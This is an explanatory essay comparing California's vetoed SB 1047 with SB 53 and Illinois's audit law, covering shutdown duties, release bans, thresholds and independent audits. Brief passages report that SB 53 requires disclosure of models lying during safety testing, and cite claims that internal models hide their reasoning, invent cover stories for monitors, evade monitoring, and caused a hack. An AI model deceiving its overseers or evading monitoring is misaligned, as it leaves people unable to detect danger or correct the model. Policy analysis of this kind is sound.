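Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He pointed to work under way at the US AI Safety Institute and in California's own agencies. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to craft it. That does little to answer Newsom, because experts can draft a bill before anyone knows which safeguards work. A better answer is that SB 1047 would have produced some of the missing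 evidence, because developers would have had to assess each model before releasing it and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat their tests.

Calvin replied that catastrophic threats from AI might appear quickly, so the veto was a gamble with the public's safety. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, blamed the technology industry's money and influence, a claim that the veto message can neither confirm nor refute.

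Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and called for severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also thought California might have to act alone. Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's comments while there was still time to amend the bill.

### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

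After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their final report came out on 17 June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach of "trust, but verify", according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. The group wrote that evidence had grown since its March draft that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that developers could lose control of their models.

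The group argued for transparency on the grounds that developers know more than anyone else about the risks of their own models. It compared them with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes several of the group's recommendations. The group recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It said whistleblower protection might need to cover more than illegal acts, because a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. It also stressed independent evaluation.

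Wiener used much of this in SB 53, but the bill that passed departed from the report in two important ways. Legislators removed the independent audits shortly before passage. They also set a threshold based on a company's revenue, although the working group had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. The group cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that had built a highly influential model. It added that a revenue test could catch a huge company from another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

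*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) quotes the three leaders as saying that the bill "moves us towards" the principles in their report. That wording is consistent with a law that carries out only some of their advice.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has two tiers. Its basic duties apply to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a short transparency report with the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury,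 it must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year. The framework must describe the company's risk thresholds and mitigations, and how it protects unreleased model weights, responds to incidents, ensures that staff carry out the framework, and manages risks from its internal use of models. For each new model, the company must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

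SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have protected more people, including contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that SB 53 does not protect a red-teamer employed by an outside firm.

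### What SB 53 added to SB 1047

SB 53 added a public report on each model. Under SB 1047, developers would have published their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, but could have kept the detailed test records private. SB 53 also added a requirement that companies justify changes to their frameworks.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. SB 1047 would have required a safety assessment before a company used a model, even internally, for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, but it did not require a regular report specifically on internal use. Regular reports matter if a company uses a powerful model for months before releasing it.

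SB 53 lengthened the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours under SB 1047 to 15 days, but it expanded reporting to include some cases in which a model deceives its developer. For example, a developer would have to report that a model lied during routine testing about how well its safeguards were working if the lie materially increased catastrophic risk. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener described this requirement as a world first. Members of the public can also report incidents.

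Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that fails to publish or follow its framework even if no harm or imminent risk results.

SB 53's omissions are more fundamental. It has no general duty to take reasonable care against critical harm, no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and no mandatory audits. It also drops the checks on cloud customers and the yearly statement of compliance, and creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

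SB 53 is closer to Anthropic's proposal of July 2024 than to SB 1047. Companies write their own frameworks, and the state mainly penalizes them for failing to make required disclosures, making false statements or not following their frameworks. Incident reports are due in 15 days, and contractors have no whistleblower protection, both as Anthropic had asked. The working group had also recommended transparency, so these similarities don't show that Anthropic's letter shaped SB 53. But SB 53 lacks what Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, liability for a defective protocol after a catastrophe. In August 2024, Anthropic had warned that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. It still supported SB 53 in 2025, and praised it for avoiding SB 1047's prescriptive mandates.

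### Which developers each text covers

| | SB 1047, enrolled bill | SB 53, statute |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Money test | More than $100 million of compute to train the model | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties only |
| Who can change the thresholds | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval, for compute; Legislature for dollar amounts | Legislature |
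| Regular review | Yearly regulations | Yearly recommendations |

In March 2024, SB 1047 also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. By June the bill had a cost test instead. Developers would have calculated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. If those prices had halved, a $150 million training run would have cost $75 million, and the bill would no longer have covered the model, even though it would have been just as capable.

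SB 1047 would have applied to companies based on what they spent on training, whereas under SB 53 a company's revenue determines whether it owes every duty or only the basic ones. A startup with no revenue that spends $200 million of its investors' money on a training run above 10^26 operations would have been fully subject to SB 1047, but owes only the basic duties under SB 53. A company with $2 billion in revenue that completes a similar run for $75 million would have been outside SB 1047, but owes every duty under SB 53. When legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, they moved companies with revenue between those figures into the lighter tier.

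The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the tiers as a way to put the stricter duties on companies with more resources. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wanted the bill to focus on the model's risk instead, and cited the working group's warning about small developers. Their objection resembles Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 did not cover small, dangerous models. SB 53 does not address that complaint, since it keeps the same compute threshold and adds a test of company size.

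SB 1047 also assigned responsibility for models that someone else had modified. Under the enrolled bill, a company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Below that level, the original developer kept its duties. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety against so much retraining. OpenAI had reported that its models began to change their behavior after 50 to 100 examples. The August amendments narrowed the original developer's responsibility to harm that its own model had caused or materially enabled.

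### Who can update the rules

SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. The bill would have barred members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated.

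SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the compute thresholds for new and fine-tuned models by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency would also have issued voluntary safety guidance and binding rules for audits. The board would have had to approve all of these before they took effect. The bill Newsom vetoed therefore had a way to keep pace with the technology, though a limited one, because the agency could not have lowered the $100 million cost threshold.

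Earlier versions of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power to change, by regulation, which developers the bill covered. The September 2025 amendments removed that power. California's Department of Technology now makes yearly recommendations to the Legislature instead, after consulting academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

The department can recommend more than the agency could have ordered under SB 1047. It can propose replacing the compute-based definition with one based on what models can do, which fits the working group's advice that the state should be able to change the metrics altogether. But it can't put its recommendations into effect. If it concludes in its first report, due by 1 January 2027, that models trained with a tenth of the current compute threshold have become dangerous, their developers will have no new duties under SB 53 until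 the Legislature amends the law.

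## Why does SB 53 contain no shutdown duty and no ban on unsafe release?

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to switch off their models. It would also have banned the use or release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has neither rule. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener built the new bill around the working group's advice on transparency. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the result as "very light-touch".

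Newsom's veto message for SB 1047 did not single out the shutdown duty or the ban on unsafe release, so their absence from SB 53 doesn't show that anyone had found them unworkable. Critics raised two objections that bear on the shutdown duty. They said SB 1047 would end open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and that developers would not know how to comply. Both objections were stronger against early drafts than against the bill that reached Newsom.

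### What the shutdown clause required

A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of the model and any derivatives the developer controlled. Derivatives included exact copies, lightly fine-tuned versions and copies combined with other software. The enrolled text from the California Legislature would have required a developer, before starting training, to have the ability to carry out a full shutdown "promptly".

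The bill would have let each developer set its own conditions for shutting a model down. The developer would have had to describe them in its safety and security protocol, in enough detail for an outsider to check, and then follow the protocol as written. A company that promised to shut down any model that copied itself to an outside server would have had to keep that promise. It could have promised less, but a court would have considered the quality of the protocol when judging whether the company had taken reasonable care.

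Shutting down a model can also do damage. If an electricity company used one to balance its grid, switching the model off without warning might cause a blackout. The bill required developers to consider, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but it did not require them to warn customers or get the state's permission.

The California Legislature's June 2024 version of the bill also expressly allowed a court to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model's weights. The enrolled bill did not mention either remedy, but the Attorney General could still have asked for an injunction, which might have had the same effect.

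### Customer checks by computing clusters

Many developers rent their computers, so the company that owns the machines can also shut down a model. SB 1047 would have placed duties on anyone operating a computing cluster above the speed threshold in Executive Order 14110. The duties would have applied whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model.

SB 1047 would have required the operator to record the customer's identity, business purpose, contact details and means of payment, and to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. The operator would have had to repeat these checks if the customer returned for another job of that size. It would also have had to log the customer's IP addresses, with the date and time of each access, and keep records of its checks for seven years in case the Attorney General asked for them. These duties would have applied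 to customers of any nationality, unlike Biden's proposed rules for cloud companies, which concerned only foreign customers.

Operators would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down any resources that such a customer was using to train or run models. This would have provided a second way to shut down a model if its developer refused to act or could not. It might also have stopped someone running a downloaded open-weight model on a very large rented cluster. But running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so most people with a downloaded copy would not have rented enough to come under the rule.

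### Would the clause have ended open-weight models?

Meta, which had released the weights of its Llama models, was among the critics. In a letter to lawmakers quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta vice president Rob Sherman warned that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses".

Developers cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. The argument against the shutdown clause is that requiring them to be able to do so would in practice have banned them from releasing the weights of any covered model. Only some versions of SB 1047 contained this requirement.

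| Version of SB 1047 | What a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| Introduced, 7 February 2024 | All copies and derivatives on computers within the "custody, control, or possession of a person" |
| Amended, 5 June 2024 | Copies and derivatives on computers held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except models obtained under a standard license |
| Committee draft, 18 June 2024 | Training, the covered model, and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
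| Enrolled, August 2024 | Training, and the covered model and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |

The objection was reasonable in February. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined "person" as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group, so the shutdown clause, read literally, covered a copy of the model on a stranger's laptop. "A person" could also be read to mean whoever was carrying out the shutdown, but a company deciding whether to publish weights would not want to depend on that reading. Developers could avoid the duty only by making a positive safety determination.

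The June amendments removed most of the doubt. They limited the shutdown duty to developers and cluster operators, and excluded models obtained under a license offered to everyone on the same terms, as open-weight licenses usually are. Two weeks later, the committee draft replaced this exception with a test of whether a developer controlled the model. The words "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, but the draft classed unmodified copies as derivatives, so downloaded copies were still outside the duty. In its analysis of that draft, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

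The enrolled bill applied the control test to the original model as well. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide favorable to the bill, concludes that developers therefore had no duty to shut down copies of released weights that other people were using. By then, the claim that the shutdown clause would end open-weight models was wrong.

The bill did not define control, which left some cases uncertain, such as when a developer licensed its model to another company that ran it on its own servers and sold access. The February text had expressly included computers "remotely provided by agreement", but the final text did not. A careful developer would probably have reserved the right in its contracts to stop the model.

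The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported the bill but argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the exception for open-weight models undermined the shutdown clause's safety purpose, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are released. If a released model proved able to design a pathogen, its developer could have complied fully with the clause while thousands of copies kept running.

For open-weight models, the protection therefore had to come before release, which gave Meta more reason to worry. SB 1047 required developers to test how outsiders might modify a model, including by removing its safeguards. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer watch for misuse, block dangerous fine-tuning or withdraw the model, as it could if it hosted the model itself. The same model might therefore have posed a reasonable risk as a hosted service and an unreasonable one as a download.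 The bill could have stopped developers from releasing the weights of the most dangerous models, though it did not ban open-weight models outright.

### Could developers have complied?

In the same letter, Sherman complained that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". But according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill prescribed no particular shutdown method, so a developer could have designed its own without relying on such standards.

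Much of the work of shutting down a model is routine. Engineers stop training runs when hardware fails or results look wrong, and a company can withdraw a hosted model by cutting off access to its servers. Keeping track of every copy, including those that staff use for experiments, is harder. A company that doesn't know where its copies are would have struggled to comply with a shutdown duty, but it would also struggle to protect those copies from theft.

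The bill set no time limit for "promptly," which could mean a minute or a day. Without a standard, an auditor might have accepted one company's six-hour procedure and rejected another's. The state could have addressed this with guidance.

SB 1047's shutdown clause was feasible largely because it required so little in the hardest cases. Developers would have had no duty to be able to shut down copies they no longer controlled, such as stolen weights or a model that had copied itself to machines elsewhere. The bill addressed those risks through separate security requirements. A shutdown duty is much more useful while the developer still controls a misbehaving model than after that control is lost.

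### The ban on unreasonable risk

The enrolled bill's release ban also restricted a developer's own use of a model. If there was an unreasonable risk that a covered model or a derivative of it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, the developer could not make the model available for commercial or public use, and could use it only for training, reasonable evaluation, or compliance with state or federal law.

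Legislators broadened this part of the bill during the summer of 2024. The law firm Foley (2024) pointed out that an earlier version banned only commercial or public use and did not address private use, so it was unclear how the bill treated in-house models. The enrolled bill resolved this by covering internal use. But legislators had also removed the earlier ban on starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained, so a developer could have finished training a dangerous model and continued to study it.

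The ban covered only some contributions to a disaster. The definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook. It also excluded harm from a model combined with other software, if the model had not contributed materially.

In addition to the ban, developers would have had a duty of reasonable care. Before training a model, they would have had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate measures against unreasonable risks. Before using or releasing it, they would have had to take reasonable care over its safeguards. They would also have had to take reasonable care to make its actions traceable to it, so that investigators could tell which model had carried out an attack.

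The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes reasonable care and unreasonable risk as extremely common legal standards. An unreasonable risk is one that a reasonable person would not accept. It adds that people already owe reasonable care under ordinary negligence law and may have to pay for foreseeable harm if they don't take it. Supporters could therefore argue that SB 1047 mostly clarified an existing duty.

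That argument fits the duty of care better than the ban. A developer could have satisfied the duty of care by using the best safeguards available and still been banned from releasing its model because the model remained too dangerous. SB 1047's ban would have applied before anyone was hurt, whereas ordinary negligence law usually requires payment afterward.

SB 1047's ban on unsafe release was vague. It did not say what probability of a critical harm was unreasonable, or whether a model's benefits could justify a higher one. Developers would have judged this first, and courts might have disagreed years later. That uncertainty could have kept a useful model off the market, or let a confident company release a dangerous one.

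### What SB 53 has instead

SB 53 leaves decisions about shutdown and release to large developers, which must follow the frameworks they write. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a framework to cover how the developer reviews its mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. But the framework need not include a promise to withhold a model that exceeds the developer's own threshold for dangerous capabilities.

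The Legislature wrote in the bill's findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". Findings explain why legislators passed a law, but they do not create a duty that the Attorney General can enforce.

SB 53 nearly included a much weaker provision on shutdown. In July 2025, Wiener agreed to an amendment that would have made large developers disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of their models that they owned and controlled. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that the amendment required only disclosure and that a developer without the ability could say so. The same amendments would have required developers to state what they would do when a model reached each threshold, and to publish their reasons for releasing every new model.

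The enacted law contains none of these three disclosures in that form. It does not mention shutdown, though developers must still describe how they respond to critical safety incidents and could choose to include shutdown in that description. The July amendment would have required about a paragraph of text from a developer, so the burden of compliance hardly explains its removal. The committee's September analysis says that the bill's author narrowed it to address opposition concerns, and lists simpler disclosure requirements among the changes.

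Unlike SB 53, New York's RAISE Act contained a ban on unsafe release like SB 1047's when the legislature first passed it. The FRONTIER Act in Congress includes a power to suspend a model.

### One dangerous model under both texts

A hypothetical developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has spent $300 million on a training run above 10^26 operations. Its staff ask 50 people with no laboratory experience to try to bypass the model's safeguards. Three succeed and obtain usable instructions, unavailable elsewhere, for making a pathogen that could cause mass casualties. If a hundred malicious users each tried once with the same success rate, about six would get the instructions. The engineers don't yet know how to fix the problem, and a rival is about to release a similar model.

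Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to assess the danger and keep a detailed record of the tests. Releasing the model would almost certainly have been illegal, because few reasonable people would accept that risk. But the developer would not have needed the state's approval first. It could have filed its statement of compliance up to 30 days after the first release, so the Attorney General might have learned of the danger only when the model was public. If the developer had published the weights, an injunction would have come too late.

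Under SB 53, whether a developer may release a model before its safeguards work depends on the developer's own framework. If the framework promises not to, the release breaks the law. If the framework lets senior managers weigh the test results against the benefits, they can approve the release. A company that made the stricter promise could also revise it and release the model the same day, because it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification.

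The developer's public report on the model would have to summarize these results without misleading readers. Few companies would want to announce that their product had failed a bioweapons test, so the disclosure requirement alone might deter the developer from releasing the model. But the developer may redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets. And if its revenue were $200 million, it would not have to publish a framework or any summary of its risk assessments.

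If the developer kept the model for its own drug research, SB 1047's ban would still have applied. But two hundred vetted employees are much less likely to misuse a model than millions of strangers, so with strict access controls and good security, the developer might have had a reasonable case for using it. That case would be weaker if the tests had instead found that the model evaded monitoring while working on its own, because keeping it inside the company would leave much of the danger in place. The ban might then have limited the developer to training and evaluating the model.

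SB 53 permits either internal use unless the developer's framework rules it out. The developer regularly sends summaries of internal-use risks to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must keep them confidential, and SB 53 gives it no power to stop the developer from using the model.

| Question | SB 1047, enrolled bill | SB 53, statute in force |
|---|---|---|
| Could the developer release the model? | Not if the risk was unreasonable | Yes, unless its own framework forbids it |
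| Could it use the model internally? | Not if the risk was unreasonable, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance | Yes, unless its own framework forbids it |
| Would rewriting its safety policy help? | No, the ban would still apply | Yes, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days |
| Must it be able to shut the model down? | Yes, from before training | No |

### The same choice at Anthropic and OpenAI

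Developers now face a similar choice. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new models altogether.

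The article's sources are anonymous and it gives no test results for a particular model, so it can't establish that any of these models poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But it shows that the question of internal use, which Foley had found unclear in the 2024 bill, now matters in practice. According to Mills, unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

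Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even when doing so is costly. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. These are the companies' own decisions. SB 53 can hold the companies to such commitments only if they write them into their frameworks, and only until they revise those frameworks.

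The article also raises a difficulty for SB 1047's approach. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. In the worked case, the developer knew about the danger because its tests had found it. But if a model can deceive its testers, a developer might release it without knowing about the danger, and a ban on unreasonable risk would not prevent that. The ability to shut the model down would then matter more, since the developer might discover the danger only after release.

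## What happened to mandatory independent audits?

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but no outside party has to check whether they do. SB 1047 would have required an independent audit every year. California legislators added a narrower audit to SB 53 in July 2025 and deleted it in September. Ten months later, Illinois enacted the first American law that requires large frontier developers to hire auditors.

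### The yearly audit in SB 1047

The California Legislature's enrolled bill would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an outside auditor each year from 1 January 2026. In June 2024 an Assembly committee had set the start date at 2028, but legislators later moved it up by two years. The auditor would have checked whether the developer met the bill's safety duties, including those on cybersecurity, shutdown, the safety and security protocol, and models that posed an unreasonable risk.

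Auditors would have been allowed to see unredacted documents where they needed them. In their report, they would have had to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had enough power to do the job, list any violations and recommend improvements. The lead auditor would have had to sign the report. The developer would have had to publish it, with redactions only to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that the law kept confidential. The developer would also have had to send a copy to the Attorney General, who could have asked for the unredacted version.

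Some of the work would have been straightforward, such as using records and interviews to check whether a company had a shutdown procedure. But the auditor would also have had to judge whether the company had taken reasonable care and whether its model posed an unreasonable risk, and courts might disagree about both. The Government Operations Agency's binding rules for audits, meant partly to protect auditors' independence, were not due until 1 January 2027. In 2026 auditors would have had to rely on "best practices for auditors", and few existed because the field was so new.

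An auditor who broke the rules intentionally or recklessly would have faced fines of up to $10 million in total for related violations. The penalty provision was badly drafted because it named auditors who violated the paragraph on publishing reports, which placed duties only on developers. The drafters probably meant the next paragraph, which barred auditors from knowingly misrepresenting facts. A dishonest auditor would still have been liable under the general wording.

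### How SB 53 gained and lost an audit

The version of SB 53 dated 8 July 2025 contained no audit requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that the bill omitted a key part of the working group's report, and Wiener agreed to add a requirement starting in 2030.

Under the new clause, auditors had to check whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol over the past year, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to tell. The clarity check mattered because a company can hardly break a promise as vague as "appropriate testing." Each audit needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the technical safety of AI models. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days, but the public would not have seen the report. The maximum fine for an auditor was $10,000, probably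 a small fraction of the audit fee.

Even before legislators deleted SB 53's audit requirement, it was much weaker than SB 1047's. Audits would have started four years later than under SB 1047, and a company with an undemanding protocol could have passed easily.

Legislators removed the audit in the amendments of 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed all of that round's cuts to "opposition concerns" without saying who had objected to audits or why. The opponents' letters it published don't explain this, because those in its July analysis addressed the text before the committee added audits, and the one in its September analysis addressed the text after legislators removed them. Even after the deletion, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further.

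### What developers must still say about outsiders

SB 53 still requires large developers to describe their use of outside assessors, both in their frameworks and for each new model, but a developer can comply by stating that it used none.

The July text would have required developers to disclose how much access any outside assessors had before release, whether they were independent, and any limits on their work or on what they could tell the public and government officials. The final law doesn't require these details, which would have let readers distinguish a month of unrestricted testing from an afternoon's demonstration.

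These remaining duties concern external evaluation, which tests the model itself, whereas an audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework. Suppose a framework promises that staff will spend 200 hours testing each model for help with biological weapons, and that the head of safety will approve the results before release. If an auditor reads the logs and finds 60 hours of testing and no approval, the developer has broken its framework, even if the model turns out to be harmless. An external evaluator would try to get weapons instructions from the model, and might succeed even if the developer had kept both promises before releasing it.

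SB 53 requires neither check. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concluded that, without audits, enforcement had become more "trust" than "verify", because catching a violation would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't cover contractors, so an auditor whom a company hired voluntarily would take a risk by reporting a violation.

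### Were there enough auditors and standards?

The most specific objections to audits came from public comments on the working group's draft report in March 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, commenters warned that there were few established outside evaluators, that there were no agreed evaluation standards, and that the science of measurement was immature. Evaluators also struggled to get access to models. Legislators had heard similar concerns about three other California bills on AI auditing.

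But these comments were mainly about external evaluation, which some commenters called auditing. Measuring how much a model helps a novice make a weapon is an unsolved scientific problem, but checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept the records and obtained the approvals is much closer to ordinary compliance work. The lack of standards was therefore a serious problem for SB 1047, whose auditors would have had to judge the risk itself, and a smaller one for the July version of SB 53.

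The committee made a similar mistake in the other direction when it defended compliance audits by quoting the working group's case for outside risk assessment. It also claimed that earlier independent audits of energy companies could have changed the course of the climate crisis. The working group had argued that outsiders could have examined the companies' evidence of harm. An auditor who checked only whether an oil company had followed its own policies might never have looked at that evidence.

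The shortage of auditors also looks less serious given how few companies would need them. Transformer reported that SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold exempted all but the largest developers, such as Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If ten companies each needed eight auditors for three months a year, that would be equivalent to 20 full-time jobs. Finding 20 people who understand both compliance and frontier models, and who don't depend on a developer for their income, would take effort, but it should not take until 2030.

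The committee argued that the state should help create a market for audits by setting a fixed date for them to begin. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to wait for a mature auditing industry, because few firms will train auditors for work that nobody has to buy. But a deadline can also attract firms that sell cheap, superficial audits, so it works better alongside rules on who may conduct them. Under SB 1047, the Government Operations Agency would have set those rules.

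### Cost, secrecy and the view from outside

Trade groups complained in general terms that SB 53 would be expensive and would expose sensitive information. The complaint about cost is weak for audits, because a $2 million audit would cost a company at the $500 million revenue threshold 0.4% of its revenue, and the leading developers a much smaller share.

The need for secrecy is a better objection. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies compared publishing a developer's security practices to a bank posting its camera locations online. An audit can partly solve this, because the auditor reads the sensitive material and the public needs to see only the conclusions. But an audit firm with several clients would hold confidential documents from rival developers, so a single theft could expose them all.

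The counterargument to these objections is that a developer's statements are hard to check from outside. Anyone can test a released model, but outsiders cannot see how well a company guards its model weights, whether a manager overruled the safety staff, or what employees do with a model before its release. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. SB 53 punishes false statements about compliance, but the Attorney General must first suspect that a statement is false.

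### Illinois brings audits back

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires a yearly audit, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement in 2025, but the state's amended law has none, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Two federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill from Anthropic, also contain audit provisions.

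The Illinois law, *Public Act 104-0538*, resembles SB 53 in most other respects. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

Illinois's AI safety law requires large developers to hire an independent third-party auditor each year. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes the audit as a check on whether the developer complies with its own safety framework. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

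| | SB 1047, enrolled bill | SB 53, July 2025 text | SB 53, statute | Illinois SB 315, statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits begin | 2026 | 2030 | No audits | 2028 |
| Who is audited | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Nobody | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
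| Audited against | The bill's safety duties | The developer's own protocol | – | The developer's own framework |
| Who sees the results | The public, with redactions; the Attorney General in full on request | The Attorney General, in summary | – | The law sets rules for publication |

The bill passed quickly with little opposition. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that it had been dormant for a year when Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the first of four amendments on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later. Members of both parties co-sponsored it. According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker argued that without guardrails the state would "allow a handful of actors to evade accountability".

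OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill, according to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said that it formalized several measures leading developers already took voluntarily. OpenAI's support is more surprising because the company had opposed SB 1047. Less than a year earlier, in August 2025, it had also asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, Transformer reported. One possible reason for its support is that a mandatory audit against a company's own framework is much less threatening than SB 1047's audit, which could have concluded that the company had been careless or its model too dangerous.

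### Does the Illinois law answer California's objections?

The bill largely addresses concerns about cost, because only companies with large revenues need an audit. It also partly addresses concerns about secrecy. LegiScan's summary lists rules on auditors' access and on the retention and publication of results, along with exemptions from the state's freedom of information law. Developers will still have to trust their auditors to keep sensitive documents safe.

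Illinois compromised on standards by having auditors check each developer's conduct against the developer's own framework. This lets audits start before anyone agrees on how to measure a model's dangers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from disclosure to verification, but the auditor verifies only whether the company keeps its own promises. A detailed framework gives the auditor more to find fault with than a vague one, so the audit could encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks.

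Illinois gave the auditing industry about eighteen months from the signing to prepare, compared with more than four years under the July version of SB 53. That is probably enough time, despite the shortage of auditors, because few audits are needed. Independence is harder to secure. The California working group valued outside evaluators partly because they lacked "commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers, but an auditor hired by a developer has a contract with it. There are also so few possible clients that losing one could cost an audit firm much of its income, which makes it harder for auditors to be blunt.

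A yearly audit also reveals breaches late. If an auditor reviews each calendar year and reports at the end of the following March, a breach in January would come to light about fourteen months later. The company might have released several newer models by then. An audit can deter a company from breaking its framework, but it is a poor way to stop a particular release.

The Illinois law may still make up for part of what California deleted. Freeman Mathis & Gary explain that it applies to developers that build, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in Illinois. A large developer based in San Francisco that serves customers in Chicago will therefore need an audit. If it uses one framework for both states, an Illinois auditor's report of a breach could also give California's Attorney General the evidence for a case under SB 53.

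## What happened to liability and fines?

California's Attorney General can sue a large developer under SB 53 for breaking its own framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed damages and much larger fines, but most of the fines would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have helped people harmed by AI win compensation.

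### Fines, damages and negligence

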